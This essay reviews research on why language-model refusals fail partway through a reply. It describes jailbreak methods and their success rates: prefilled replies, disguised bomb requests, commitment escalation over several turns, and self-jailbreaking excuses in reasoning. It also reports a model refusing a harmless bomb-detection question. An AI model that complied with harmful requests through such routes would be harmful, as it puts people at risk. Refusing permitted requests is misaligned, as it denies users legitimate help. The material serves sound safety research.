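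This is a covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing at that position. The harm horizon is Young's term for the point after which the harm is settled. If replies that open with a refusal always stay safe and replies that open by complying always turn out harmful, the horizon comes right after the opening.

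Young's result is close to a formal version of what Qi and colleagues said about reinforcement learning, but it adds that the expected harm depends on how the model itself would continue. A model that never turns back from a harmful opening has an early horizon, so this kind of training gives it no signal for learning to turn back, while a model that sometimes recovers would still get one. A signal of exactly zero is probably rare in practice, but Young also shows that the signal shrinks as a position's influence on harm shrinks.

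A word that comes late in a refusal, and to which the model gives a very low probability, would help distinguish the three theories. Lyu and colleagues' account implies that the model should learn a lot from the word. Bach and colleagues' account implies that it should learn less because the word comes late. On Young's account, how much it learns depends on whether the word could change how harmful the reply is.

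The nearest thing to such a test is in *ShallowDefend* (2026), which describes a model trained to write an assessment of the conversation before deciding whether to answer. The effect of training on this model's predictions was spread over the assessment rather than concentrated in the first few tokens. It peaked around the token that announces the decision, then faded. Young's theory predicts roughly this pattern, because the decision determines the outcome. Lyu and colleagues' theory could explain it if the decision is also the hardest token to predict. The pattern is harder to reconcile with a theory based on position alone.

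None of the theories makes shallow alignment inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how strongly preference training suppressed the tokens of harmful answers at positions 20 to 100. The standard method had some effect, averaging 3.3 on the paper's scale, and training in stages raised the average to 9.0. After the reasoning-based safety training described in *SAVeR²* (2026), the model's predictions differed from the base model's throughout replies to harmful requests but stayed close to them on general requests.

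### A harmful phrase in the middle of a refusal

A model may still be vulnerable after refusing for a whole paragraph, which suggests that protection stopping after a few tokens is not the only problem. In an experiment by Lyu and colleagues, harmful phrases inserted into refusals worked more than 75% of the time on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. Longer phrases generally worked better, but even ten tokens could be enough.

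Lyu and colleagues found that starting with a refusal gave Llama-2-7B-Chat no measurable protection against harmful text inserted later in the reply. They gave the model further training on ordinary refusals, then inserted 25 tokens of a harmful answer either at the start of its reply or inside a refusal. The model continued the harmful answer in 75.3% of cases when the tokens came at the start and 76.6% when they came inside a refusal. With 100 tokens, the rates were 84.3% and 85.8%.

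These rates may be too high. Lyu and colleagues counted a success whenever the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, so harmless continuations, muddled ones, and refusals in unusual words would all count. This test is cruder than the judge models used in the FAR.AI study. The comparison between the two places is more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because the same rule applied to both.

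The result is evidence against treating depth as the whole problem, and it is why Lyu and colleagues train models on harmful phrases throughout a reply, whereas Qi and colleagues used them only at the start. When a long refusal is followed by a short harmful phrase, the model could continue either one. In these tests it usually continued the more recent text, even though the refusal's length would suggest the opposite. The definition of autoregressive consistency does not predict this preference for recent text.

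The gap in the training data explains the result more easily. Ordinary refusals don't contain harmful phrases halfway through, so a model trained on them has no more practice at recovering in the middle of a reply than at the beginning.

### Models that do not write from left to right

All of this evidence comes from models that write one token after another, so the first words of a reply are also the first to be chosen. Diffusion language models, which fill in a reply over several passes, make it possible to separate a word's position from when it is chosen. *Beyond Token Positions* does this with LLaDA and Dream, each of which has a base version and a version trained to follow instructions and refuse.

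These models can fill in any part of a reply first, but when the trained versions refused, the words signaling refusal usually appeared within the first 8% of the passes and the first 8% of the positions in the reply.

The researchers then fixed a short phrase of agreement at different positions in a 128-token reply before the first pass. The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe reply.

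| Trained model | No phrase | Phrase at the start | Phrase halfway through | Phrase three quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 1.3% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The phrase was in place equally early in every case, so these differences are due to its position in the reply. The opening is evidently special even for a model that is free to write it last. A refusal phrase had a matching effect on the base models. It cut LLaDA's rate from 86.3% to 7.7% when placed at the start of the reply, but only to 41.9% when placed three quarters of the way through.

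The pattern may arise partly because a phrase of agreement three quarters of the way through a reply leaves only about 30 tokens for a harmful answer. Another likely reason is that these models also learned from text written by people, who normally decline at the beginning. Either way, writing from left to right can't be the whole cause.

Timing matters as well. LLaDA's rate with a phrase late in the reply is nearly 30%, far above its usual 1.3%, so a phrase fixed in an early pass can affect the outcome from almost anywhere in the reply. In another test, the researchers fixed a refusal word in place at a chosen pass if the model ranked it first at some position. This made the base models safer in the earliest passes but had little effect after about the eighth. The test is slightly biased against later passes, because the researchers could intervene only when a refusal word still ranked first,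 which may have been rare by then.

These two effects can't be separated in a left-to-right model, because it always settles the opening words of a reply first. This overlap probably makes the opening more important than it would otherwise be. However, the evidence from diffusion models is limited to two fairly simple systems, and the researchers did not study how training produced the pattern.

Most unsafe replies showed some sign of refusal as they were generated. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies and 96% of Dream's, a refusal word was at some point the model's first choice for one of the first 16 positions. In LLaDA's safe replies, this signal lasted an average of 21 passes before the model fixed a word in place, compared with about 7 in its unsafe replies. The model fixed a refusal word in 98% of the safe replies and 4% of the unsafe ones.

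## What happens inside a model that has started to comply?

Like the two diffusion models, an ordinary left-to-right model can come close to refusing while it complies. The most detailed evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces the bomb reply from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The trace suggests that the model detected late what the request was for, and that for a few words it could still have switched to refusing. After that, it was almost certain to continue to the end of the clause or sentence.

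### How to trace a reply

At each token, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, few of which a person can interpret individually. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model. It has 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often stand for something recognisable, such as bombs or the start of a sentence. For a given word of the reply, the researchers could draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that made the word more or less likely and the earlier features that activated them.

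The replacement model only approximates Haiku, so a graph gives hypotheses about Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested these by turning features up or down in Haiku and checking whether the reply changed as the graph predicted.

The researchers began with the undisguised request, which Haiku refuses. Features for bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These in turn activated features for harmful requests in general, which led Haiku to start its reply with "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

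### From the first word to the end of the sentence

In the disguised request, the model had to work out the dangerous word from other words. The graph suggests that it wrote the word without first understanding it. Separate groups of features each contributed a piece of the word, and no feature put the pieces together. The model could not respond to the word's meaning until the word was in the reply, so it had no earlier chance to refuse.

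The model did not refuse then either, but went on to restate the request. The graphs for those few words mostly show copying and grammar. Features for bombs and for a request for instructions were active, but the features for making a bomb became active only after the model had written that phrase itself. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had both halves of the request but had not connected them.

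To test whether a missing connection explains the delay, researchers activated one of the features that represent making a bomb as soon as the dangerous word appeared. This could make the model refuse immediately, while turning up more general bomb features raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most. However, the successful test set the feature to ten times the strength it had later in the reply. The result shows that the connection can trigger a refusal, but not that its absence fully explains the delay.

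After the restatement, the features that represent bomb-making reached about 80% of their level for the undisguised request. The table shows how the reply could continue.

| Point in the reply | What could happen next |
|---|---|
| Just after restating the request | About a 5% chance of writing "I" and refusing |
| One word later | About 30% of completions back out before giving specifics |
| After the first specific detail | Almost certain to continue to the end of the clause or sentence |
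| Start of the next sentence | The reply turns to refusal with "However" |

The first two figures count different kinds of refusal, so they do not show that the chance of refusing rose sixfold in one word. The 5% covers only replies that break off and start again with "I", while the 30% covers replies that stay vague and decline within the same sentence. Vague replies were still possible at the earlier point, so the total chance of backing out there was probably higher than 5%. The numbers also depend on the exact request. With slight changes to the disguise, such as a different word, the model refused with high probability at the same stage.

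Lindsey and colleagues attribute the near-certainty after the first detail to grammar and self-consistency. Grammar can't fully explain it, because the replies in which the model backed out were grammatical too. In ordinary text, a list of specifics usually continues as a list, and the model has learned to predict this. This is a small example of what Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency.

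Other models also register harm late. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B with those typical of harmful and harmless text. Some jailbreaks made the prompt look harmless by this measure, but the model's states still resembled those for harmful text while it wrote the answer. In two of the three kinds of jailbreak they tested, a signal linked to refusal also rose strongly during the reply, but the reply continued. Chua and colleagues conclude that the signal came too late, though their measurements can't rule out that it was too weak.

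A model can have the information it needs to refuse a harmful request and still comply. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, gave small open models plainly harmful requests and prefilled the start of each reply. A simple classifier, applied to each model's internal state at the end of the request, classified the requests as harmful even when the model went on to comply. The prefill comes later in the text, so it could not have affected that result, but it cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 100% to 3%.

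### Why refusal waits for a new sentence

Haiku's reply switched from complying to refusing at a full stop. According to the graph, features for harmful requests combined there with "new sentence" features, which are active at the ends of sentences, to make "However" more likely. Another group of refusal features made "However" less likely and a blunt refusal starting with "I" more likely.

Lindsey and colleagues then set the "new sentence" features to zero in two ways. In the first, they froze the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier token. Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly instead, which suggests that the features affect the wording of the refusal when attention is fixed. In the second, they let the attention patterns change in response, and Haiku went on complying. The features therefore also seem to affect whether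 the model refuses at all, mainly by changing which earlier words it draws on.

If a new sentence gives the model an opportunity to refuse, the model should refuse later or not at all when its reply has no sentence breaks. When Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku write without punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective, and in their example Haiku continued without refusing. They give no success rate for this test. Small changes to the request had large effects elsewhere, so the instruction about punctuation may have had effects unrelated to sentence breaks.

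*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes the result as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. People can stop mid-sentence to correct themselves, and nothing in how a model writes prevents it from doing the same. But it has probably seen few examples of fluent written answers that stop mid-clause.

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) put 210 harmful questions to five open chat models, either as complete questions or with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. Every model gave harmful answers more often when given the unfinished sentence. When the models refused, they usually did so after the sentence had ended, and later still if the instructions discouraged them from ending it.

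The wording of the unfinished sentence made a large difference. Wordings that led naturally into a procedure produced many harmful answers, while those that signalled a correction produced fewer than the complete questions did. A model seems to stop complying more easily where a change of direction would read naturally, and the end of a sentence is the most common of these places.

Kim and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that become more active at sentence-ending punctuation. In two models with about 4 billion parameters each, raising these neurons' activity from a quarter of its normal level to twice its normal level produced more immediate refusals. At four times the normal level, refusals became less common and the models wrote unrelated text. The initial increase in refusals supports a causal link between ending a sentence and refusing, but the results at the highest level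 suggest that forcing sentences to end would be a clumsy safeguard.

### What the trace could not show

The attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. A graph can show that information about a bomb travelled from one word to another, but not why the model drew on the earlier word. The two experiments with the "new sentence" features gave opposite results because of attention, so the graph left out the part of the mechanism that determined whether Haiku refused.

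The graphs also show only active features, so they can't explain why refusal stayed inactive after the dangerous word appeared. Lindsey and colleagues had to search for candidates by hand, and found two features linked to harmful requests or refusals. Both were weakly active on the word, at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels for the undisguised request. They proposed that the model had failed to connect "bomb" with "make" after comparing graphs, and the experiment with the activated feature supports this only indirectly.

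The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They applied the new method to simpler tasks, such as repeating a name or answering a multiple-choice question, and did not revisit the jailbreak.

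Kwon tested the role of attention more directly, though in much smaller models. After prefilling a reply from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kwon blocked the next few tokens from attending to the prefill, and the refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%. The rate was only 1% when Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt, and 4% when Kwon blocked attention to the prefill only later in the reply. The model evidently kept attending to the prefill as it wrote the first several words after it, and this helped keep it complying.

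The same cut also worked on the base version of the model, where it reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%. The comparison cut left it at 64%. A base model has no trained refusal for a prefill to suppress, so most of the prefill's effect must come from the model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given. Safety training did affect what replaced compliance. When the cut made compliance less likely, the chat version shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base version did.

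After the cut, the chat model still didn't refuse in three quarters of its replies. Many of those replies weren't harmful either, since harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Cutting the link seems to have disrupted harmful answers more reliably than it restored refusals. Kwon generated only 18 tokens per reply for the main comparisons, so "later in the reply" means within the first sentence or two.

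### A refusal can carry on too

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025) described a second attempt to disguise the bomb request, by spelling out the dangerous word letter by letter. Haiku seemed to refuse this more readily than the plain request, though the researchers had expected it to refuse slightly less readily.

The graph for the start of this refusal contained no features specific to making a bomb. It ran from features for bombs almost directly to features for harmful requests, which suggested that the verb in the request hardly mattered. The researchers therefore changed "make" to "detect", turning the request into a reasonable safety question. Haiku still refused, with almost the same first sentence. It declined to give advice about "creating explosives or weapons", although the user had not asked for any.

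A graph for the word "creating" suggests how the model came to write it. Once the reply had begun "I do not provide", the sentence had to name something to decline. The model combined the subject of bombs with the kind of thing it normally refuses, and so declined a request that nobody had made.

The researchers tested this explanation by setting groups of features to minus ten times their original strength. When they did this to the features that promote the word "bomb", the sentence became a refusal to help identify or detect particular people or groups, which Claude also refuses to do but which has nothing to do with bombs. When they did it to the features for refusing, the sentence ended with "bomb detection", which describes the request correctly but isn't a topic that Haiku normally declines to discuss.

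In the second test, the model still completed its refusal even though the features for refusing were strongly suppressed. The opening words were already in place, and they alone seem to have been enough to make it finish the sentence. Coherence can therefore keep a model refusing as well as answering, even when the refusal is a mistake. When the same question about detecting a bomb was disguised as in the earlier trace, the model gave a full and harmless answer.

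None of this explains why Haiku started to refuse. The graph led back mainly to error nodes, which stand for the parts of the computation the replacement model doesn't capture. The researchers speculated that spelled-out words resemble jailbreaks from Haiku's training, but found no direct evidence for this. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

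Haiku didn't switch to answering the harmless request when it began a new sentence, either. After declining, it recommended contacting local law enforcement and stopped. One example can't show that models have more trouble switching out of a refusal than out of an answer, and the harmful phrases that Lyu and colleagues inserted into refusals usually did turn two older models away from refusing.

### Safety heads and continuation heads

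If compliance and refusal compete inside a model, researchers may be able to find the parts that favour each. Deng, Yang and colleagues looked for them in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), among the attention heads of two small models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each layer of these models has many heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way.

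Deng and colleagues gave the models harmful requests with a short phrase agreeing to help. The models usually refused when the phrase was part of the user's message, but complied more often when it came at the start of the reply. Because the wording was the same in both cases, the researchers could look for heads that responded to the change of position.

They did this with path patching, which copies the output of one head from one run of the model into another. They scored each head with

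effect = D(refusing run ‖ complying run) − D(refusing run ‖ patched run)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions, the same measure that Qi and colleagues used to compare base and chat models. If copying a single head makes the complying run predict what the refusing run predicts, the second term falls to zero and the head gets a high score.

The score means this only if the copied output comes from the refusing run. Deng and colleagues describe copying in the opposite direction, which would give the highest scores to heads that do nothing. They probably ran the experiment correctly and described it wrongly, because only a few heads stood out.

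The researchers took the ten highest-scoring heads and set the output of each to zero while the model replied to prefilled requests. They called a head a safety head if this made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if it made them less common. They then removed or amplified several heads of the same kind together. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat on three sets of harmful requests.

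| Test set | No change | Three safety heads removed | Three continuation heads removed | Three safety heads × 5 | Three continuation heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Removing three random heads changed the rates by no more than one percentage point, so the chosen heads clearly matter. Removal is also a better guide to what the heads normally do than multiplying their output by five, which pushes the model well outside its usual range. The continuation heads make a fairly modest contribution by that measure, since the model still gave harmful answers to 11.2% of AdvBench requests without them. The jump to 64.2% mainly shows how easily amplifying a few heads can make the model comply.

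The safety heads also have different functions in the two models. To test recognition of harm separately from refusal, Deng and colleagues asked each model to say yes or no to whether a request was harmful. Removing Llama's safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. Removing Qwen's made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold cut its recognition rate from 97.1% to 44.6%. They conclude that Llama's safety heads help it recognise harm, whereas Qwen's make it refuse, even when it only has to answer a question about the request. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because such strong amplification could also have impaired its answers in other ways.

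A model's ability to refuse extends beyond three heads. In an experiment reported in *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), removing up to 20 safety-linked heads from each of three open models changed at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals. The requests came without any attack, so the models had little pushing them to answer, and other heads could presumably make up for the missing ones. Deng and colleagues used prefilled replies, where refusal and compliance were more evenly matched and losing a few heads could change the outcome.

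Reasoning models may also have something like continuation heads. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that a small share of the heads in these models push strongly against refusal, and calls them refusal suppression heads.

### Steering the competition

Deng and colleagues turned their finding into a method for making a model safer without retraining it. For each new token, they run the model three times on the same text. One run is normal, one has amplified safety heads, and one has amplified continuation heads. Each run gives every possible next token a score z, and the method combines them as

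z = z_normal + α ( z_safety − z_continuation )

where α sets the strength of the correction. A token gains if stronger safety heads favour it more than stronger continuation heads do.

Suppose that in the normal run, a word that continues a harmful answer scores 4 and a word that starts a refusal scores 2, which makes the harmful word about seven times as likely. Suppose also that the harmful word scores 3.5 in the safety run and 4.5 in the continuation run, while the refusal word scores 3 in the safety run and 1.5 in the continuation run. With α at 3, the harmful word's score drops to 1 and the refusal word's score rises to 6.5, so the model refuses.

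On MaliciousInstruct, this steering cut the attack success rate from 58% to 10% for Llama and from 68% to 7% for Qwen. Steering random heads instead of the chosen ones left the rates at 53% and 67%. The researchers seem to have picked α using the same test sets as for the final figures, so the improvement on new requests might be somewhat smaller. Steering also lowered Qwen's score on a standard instruction-following test from 72.5% to 61.6%, and most of that drop occurred even with random heads.

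Running the model three times for every token roughly triples the computation for each reply. To avoid this, Deng and colleagues trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered version's predictions with only one run per token. The copies' attack success rates on MaliciousInstruct were 12% for Llama and 5% for Qwen, and Qwen's instruction-following score recovered to 71.9%. Ordinary training on refusals gave similar attack success rates on this test set, 10% and 11%, but lowered Qwen's instruction-following score to 59.2%. The main advantage of the copies was therefore that they kept more of the models' other abilities.

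These rates come from replies that the researchers cut off after 32 tokens, about two dozen words. They chose this limit because a model usually shows early whether it will refuse or continue. But a reply that gives some harmful help and then refuses to continue after the cut-off would count as a successful attack, and one that declines at first and complies later would count as safe. Since the formula applies to every token, it might also help a model turn back later in a reply, but testing that would require longer replies.

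## Does compliance build up over a conversation or a chain of reasoning?

Haiku's reply about the bomb went from complying to refusing within two sentences, but a conversation gives compliance much longer to build up. A user can start with harmless questions and move gradually towards a harmful one, and some models then answer a request they would have refused at the start. This looks like momentum, which means that compliance so far in a reply, conversation or chain of reasoning makes further compliance more likely. But there are other possible explanations, and reading the conversation afterwards can't rule them out.

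### Why a model might give in late

The text a model continues includes its own earlier replies. If they were all helpful, another helpful reply fits the pattern, which would be momentum in the strict sense. Alternatively, the conversation may make the final request look milder. A question about which cleaning products give off toxic fumes reads differently after ten messages about childproofing a kitchen, even if the model wrote none of them. The conversation may also have had no effect, and the model would have answered the final request if the user had opened with it.

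Call the final request r, the user's earlier messages u and the model's earlier replies a. The simplest test compares

P(comply | r)   with   P(comply | u, a, r)

If the two are about equal, the request would have worked alone and nothing has built up. If the second is higher, the conversation matters, but the cause could be u or a. To separate them, a researcher has to keep u and r the same and change only a. That comparison is still imperfect because replacing a helpful reply with a refusal also marks the subject as off limits, which makes the final request look worse. Ideally, every word would stay the same and only the apparent author would change. Deng and colleagues did this on a small scale by moving a phrase of agreement from the user's message to the start of the model's reply.

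Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested seven models with and without the earlier conversation. Including it made harmful answers much more common in some cases, made little difference in others and occasionally made them rarer. Some final requests often got harmful answers even without it. Momentum is therefore at most part of the explanation, and a study that tests only whole conversations will probably overstate its effect.

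Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, kept the final request fixed and found that models complied less often when the earlier conversation was shorter, was in a different order or contained a refusal. The effect of order is hard to explain if the final request would have worked alone. It fits either of the other explanations, since a shuffled conversation is both a less coherent context and a less consistent record of helping.

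Li and colleagues also tracked an internal signal linked to refusal in a small Llama model. The signal fell with every turn, which they attribute partly to the model conditioning on its own compliant replies. But nearly all of the fall came at the first turn, when the model had hardly any compliant replies to condition on, so most of it was probably due to how the conversation framed the request.

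### The foot in the door

The idea that agreeing to a small request leads to agreeing to a larger one comes from research on people. In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported an experiment in which a caller asked women in California a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house to list every household product. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had not been called before. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

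Freedman and Fraser also tested whether the first call alone was enough. Among women who had received a call but no request, 28% later agreed to the visit, compared with 33% of those who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked any. So most of the effect seems to have depended on actually doing the small favour.

Later estimates are lower. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis, found that even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the large one was 0.17. That is roughly the difference between 41.5% and 58.5% of people agreeing. The correlation in the soap experiment was about 0.32. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* notes that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original. Its direct replications found an effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and no significant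 effect in either country in 2013.

Burger (1999) argues in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* that several processes combine to produce the effect. For example, people who have helped once may come to see themselves as helpful, or may want to act consistently. According to the meta-analysis, the effect requires a request that serves some social good, and it doesn't depend on the time between the two requests. Neither finding applies easily to a chatbot. The harmful requests in safety tests serve no social good, and without a separate memory system, a model's earlier reply can affect a later one only while it remains in the text the model is reading.

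### Commitment experiments on models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested whether techniques that persuade people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. They tested seven techniques, each against its own control, with 1,000 conversations for every combination of request, technique and condition. In the commitment condition, the user first got the model to fulfil a milder request of the same kind. In the control, the user made only the final request.

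Commitment raised compliance from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for the drug. It was still the most reliable of the seven techniques in tests with three more insults and two more drugs.

The drug request clearly would not have worked alone in that wording, but it did work in others. In the controls for the other six techniques, which also left out the persuasive element, compliance with the same request ranged from 1.0% to 99.9%. The model's refusal was evidently fragile, and earlier compliance was only one of several things that could remove it. The commitment control also had no earlier turn, so the experiment changed u and a together and can't separate the effect of the model's own compliance from that of the milder context. Freedman and Fraser controlled for something similar with a call that made no request, but the experiment on models had no equivalent.

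In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the cases. In the rest, the model either complied almost every time or refused almost every time, with or without persuasion.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger experiment on three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. This time, all the requests asked how to make regulated substances. The researchers chose six requests that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, which left room for persuasion to make a difference. The compliance rates are therefore weak evidence about requests the models refuse firmly.

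Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, a much smaller effect than in the first experiment. Commitment again did better than average:

| Models and request | Final request alone | After a milder request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, insult | 18.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, drug | 0.7% | 100% |
| Three reasoning models, regulated substances | 47% | 83% |

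The commitment control again had no earlier turn, but the experiment's reciprocity results hint at which explanation is right. To test reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour, the user supplied instructions for a milder substance and then asked about the regulated one. The model complied 24% or 31% of the time, depending on how much effort the user claimed to have made. In the commitment condition, where the model had written the milder answer itself, it complied 83% of the time.

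Compliance in the reciprocity condition was below the 47% for the plain request. If the milder material only made the final request look more ordinary, it should have raised compliance at least somewhat in both conditions. The result suggests that who wrote the earlier answer matters, as the momentum explanation predicts. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not design the two conditions for this comparison and worded them differently. A user who provides drug instructions may also look more suspicious than one who only asks for them.

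Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learned the pattern from human writing, in which people usually follow through on what they have started, and from training that rewards cooperative replies. Explicit reasoning did not remove the effect, but it sometimes helped a model detect the persuasion attempt. In one flattery condition, a model's reasoning included the sentence "The user is trying to butter me up."

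### A case where earlier compliance made no difference

Earlier compliance doesn't always lead to more of it. In an informal experiment in 2026, an independent researcher asked eight models questions that had no true answer, such as the capital of an invented country. When instructed always to answer and never to refuse, the models still declined to make something up 53.7% of the time. When they had first answered three real factual questions, they declined 54.3% of the time. The 0.6-percentage-point difference is well within chance, and if compliance had built up, the models would have declined less often, not slightly more.

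The researcher argues that jailbreaks over several turns work by building up a pattern of saying yes, whereas the instruction works by overriding the model's option to decline. If the override is already at full strength, a record of compliance can't add to it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the figures, because the models still declined more than half the time. Two of the eight almost never made anything up, but the fabrication rates of the other six could have risen or fallen.

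A simpler explanation is that answering a real question correctly isn't a step towards inventing an answer, whereas giving a mild insult is a step towards giving a worse one. Earlier answers did matter when they were about the same subject as the invented question. After three real geography questions, the models declined to invent an answer about a made-up place 72.2% of the time, perhaps because the contrast made the place stand out. In medicine the effect was reversed, and the rate fell from 70.5% to 42.2%. The medical result is uncertain because the two scoring methods barely agreed on the non-geography questions. Still, the content of the earlier replies seems to matter more than the fact that the model complied.

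### Models that talk themselves into complying

In a chain of reasoning, the model writes everything between the request and the answer, so if the request starts to look milder along the way, the model's own reasoning is the cause.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models that had learned to refuse harmful requests often complied with them after further training on harmless reasoning problems, mainly in mathematics and code. Before the extra training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards the rate was between 60% and 95%, although the requests contained no attempt to trick the models. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was fairly low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was the same before and after.

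Yong and Bach use the term "self-jailbreaking" when a model's reasoning supplies an excuse for answering a harmful request. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested it. Other models decided that a question was hypothetical, or that answering might do some good. Such excuses appeared in the reasoning behind roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

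The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, their reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether each request was safe, they answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time.

To see what an excuse does inside a model, Yong and Bach looked for two directions in its internal state, one associated with complying and one with judging a request harmful. They found these by comparing the model's states under instructions that encouraged or discouraged each response. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, they calculated

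score = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖V‖

where h is the internal state, v is the direction at that layer, and ‖V‖ is the combined length of the directions at all layers, which makes layers comparable. A higher score means that the state points further in that direction.

They then took 102 cases of self-jailbreaking, stopped the model at the excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving everything before it unchanged. After the original excuses, the harm score fell by an average of 2.9 and the compliance score rose by 3.1. After the rewritten sentences, the scores changed by only 0.1 and −0.2. This is good evidence that the excuse itself, not just the passage of time, makes the request register as less harmful. A model that settles on an innocent reading has arguably changed its plan, which would make this closer to a mistake than to a slip.

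The excuses can't explain all of the compliance, since many of the harmful answers came without one. Yong and Bach also measured the compliance score at the last token of the request, before any reasoning. It was strongly negative in the original model and strongly positive after the extra training, so much of the shift towards complying was in place before the model began its reply.

Yong and Bach could also reverse the effect. Without intervention, the model gave at least an outline of an answer about 90% of the time after an excuse. When they pushed its internal state back towards judging the request harmful, it refused more often, and stronger pushes produced more refusals. This shows that a model can still refuse after it has produced reasons to comply. It is weaker evidence that the fall in the harm score caused the compliance, since a strong enough push might produce a refusal from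 almost any starting point.

Adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the training data raised the refusal rate on the safety tests above 95%. Even then, about 37% of the model's safe replies contained an excuse somewhere in the reasoning. Excuses evidently make compliance more likely, but the model can still reply safely after making one.

### A refusal signal that drops at the last moment

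*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes a different course of events. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. The probe's output at each token is

refusal score = σ(W · h + b)

where h is again the internal state, W and b are learned from examples, and σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. The researchers tracked this score from the start of a harmful request to the end of the model's reasoning.

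In reasoning models with poor safety records, the score rose gradually and then levelled off at about the same value as in related models that refuse reliably. It dropped sharply only at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that ends the reasoning just before the answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Models with better safety records had little or no cliff, and in some the score rose at the end.

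The refusal probe may partly be detecting harmful subjects, because its examples of refusal came from a set of harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. If so, the high score during the reasoning would show that the model has detected the harm, but not necessarily that it is about to refuse. The drop is harder to dismiss as a quirk of the closing tokens, since the safer models write them too. The attention heads that lower the score at that point also affect the model's answers, since removing about 3% of all heads, chosen for this effect on the probe's score, cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10% in poorly aligned models.

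This appears to contradict Yong and Bach, who found that the sense of harm weakened during the reasoning, but the two studies measured different signals. Yong and Bach followed individual sentences in cases chosen because they contained an excuse. The other study stretched chains of different lengths onto a common scale, which could hide brief dips.

The results may also describe two stages of the same process. In the refusal cliff experiments, cutting a model's reasoning short and making it answer straight away shrank the cliff and made the model refuse more often. The drop comes at the end, but its size seems to depend on what the model wrote earlier. Attention heads can draw on any earlier token, so an excuse written halfway through could have its main effect at the closing tokens, where the model turns from reasoning to answering. Measuring both signals in the same chains, with and without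 the excuses, would test this.

In the FAR.AI tests, GPT-OSS-120B resisted general-purpose prefills much better when it reasoned before answering. A chain of reasoning can apparently strengthen or weaken a refusal, depending on what the model has learned to write in it.

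## Is a refusal that fails partway a capture error?

Some models seem to reassess a harmful request before complying with it, while others comply even though they still detect the harm. Only the second kind of failure could be a slip, because a slip requires the right intention. A failed refusal would be a capture error in Norman's sense only if a more practised routine took over, both routines shared their early steps, the choice point passed without a change of course, and the original intention survived the error.

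By these standards, some failed refusals look like slips, but the best-studied kind, the reply with a prefill, is a rather poor match.

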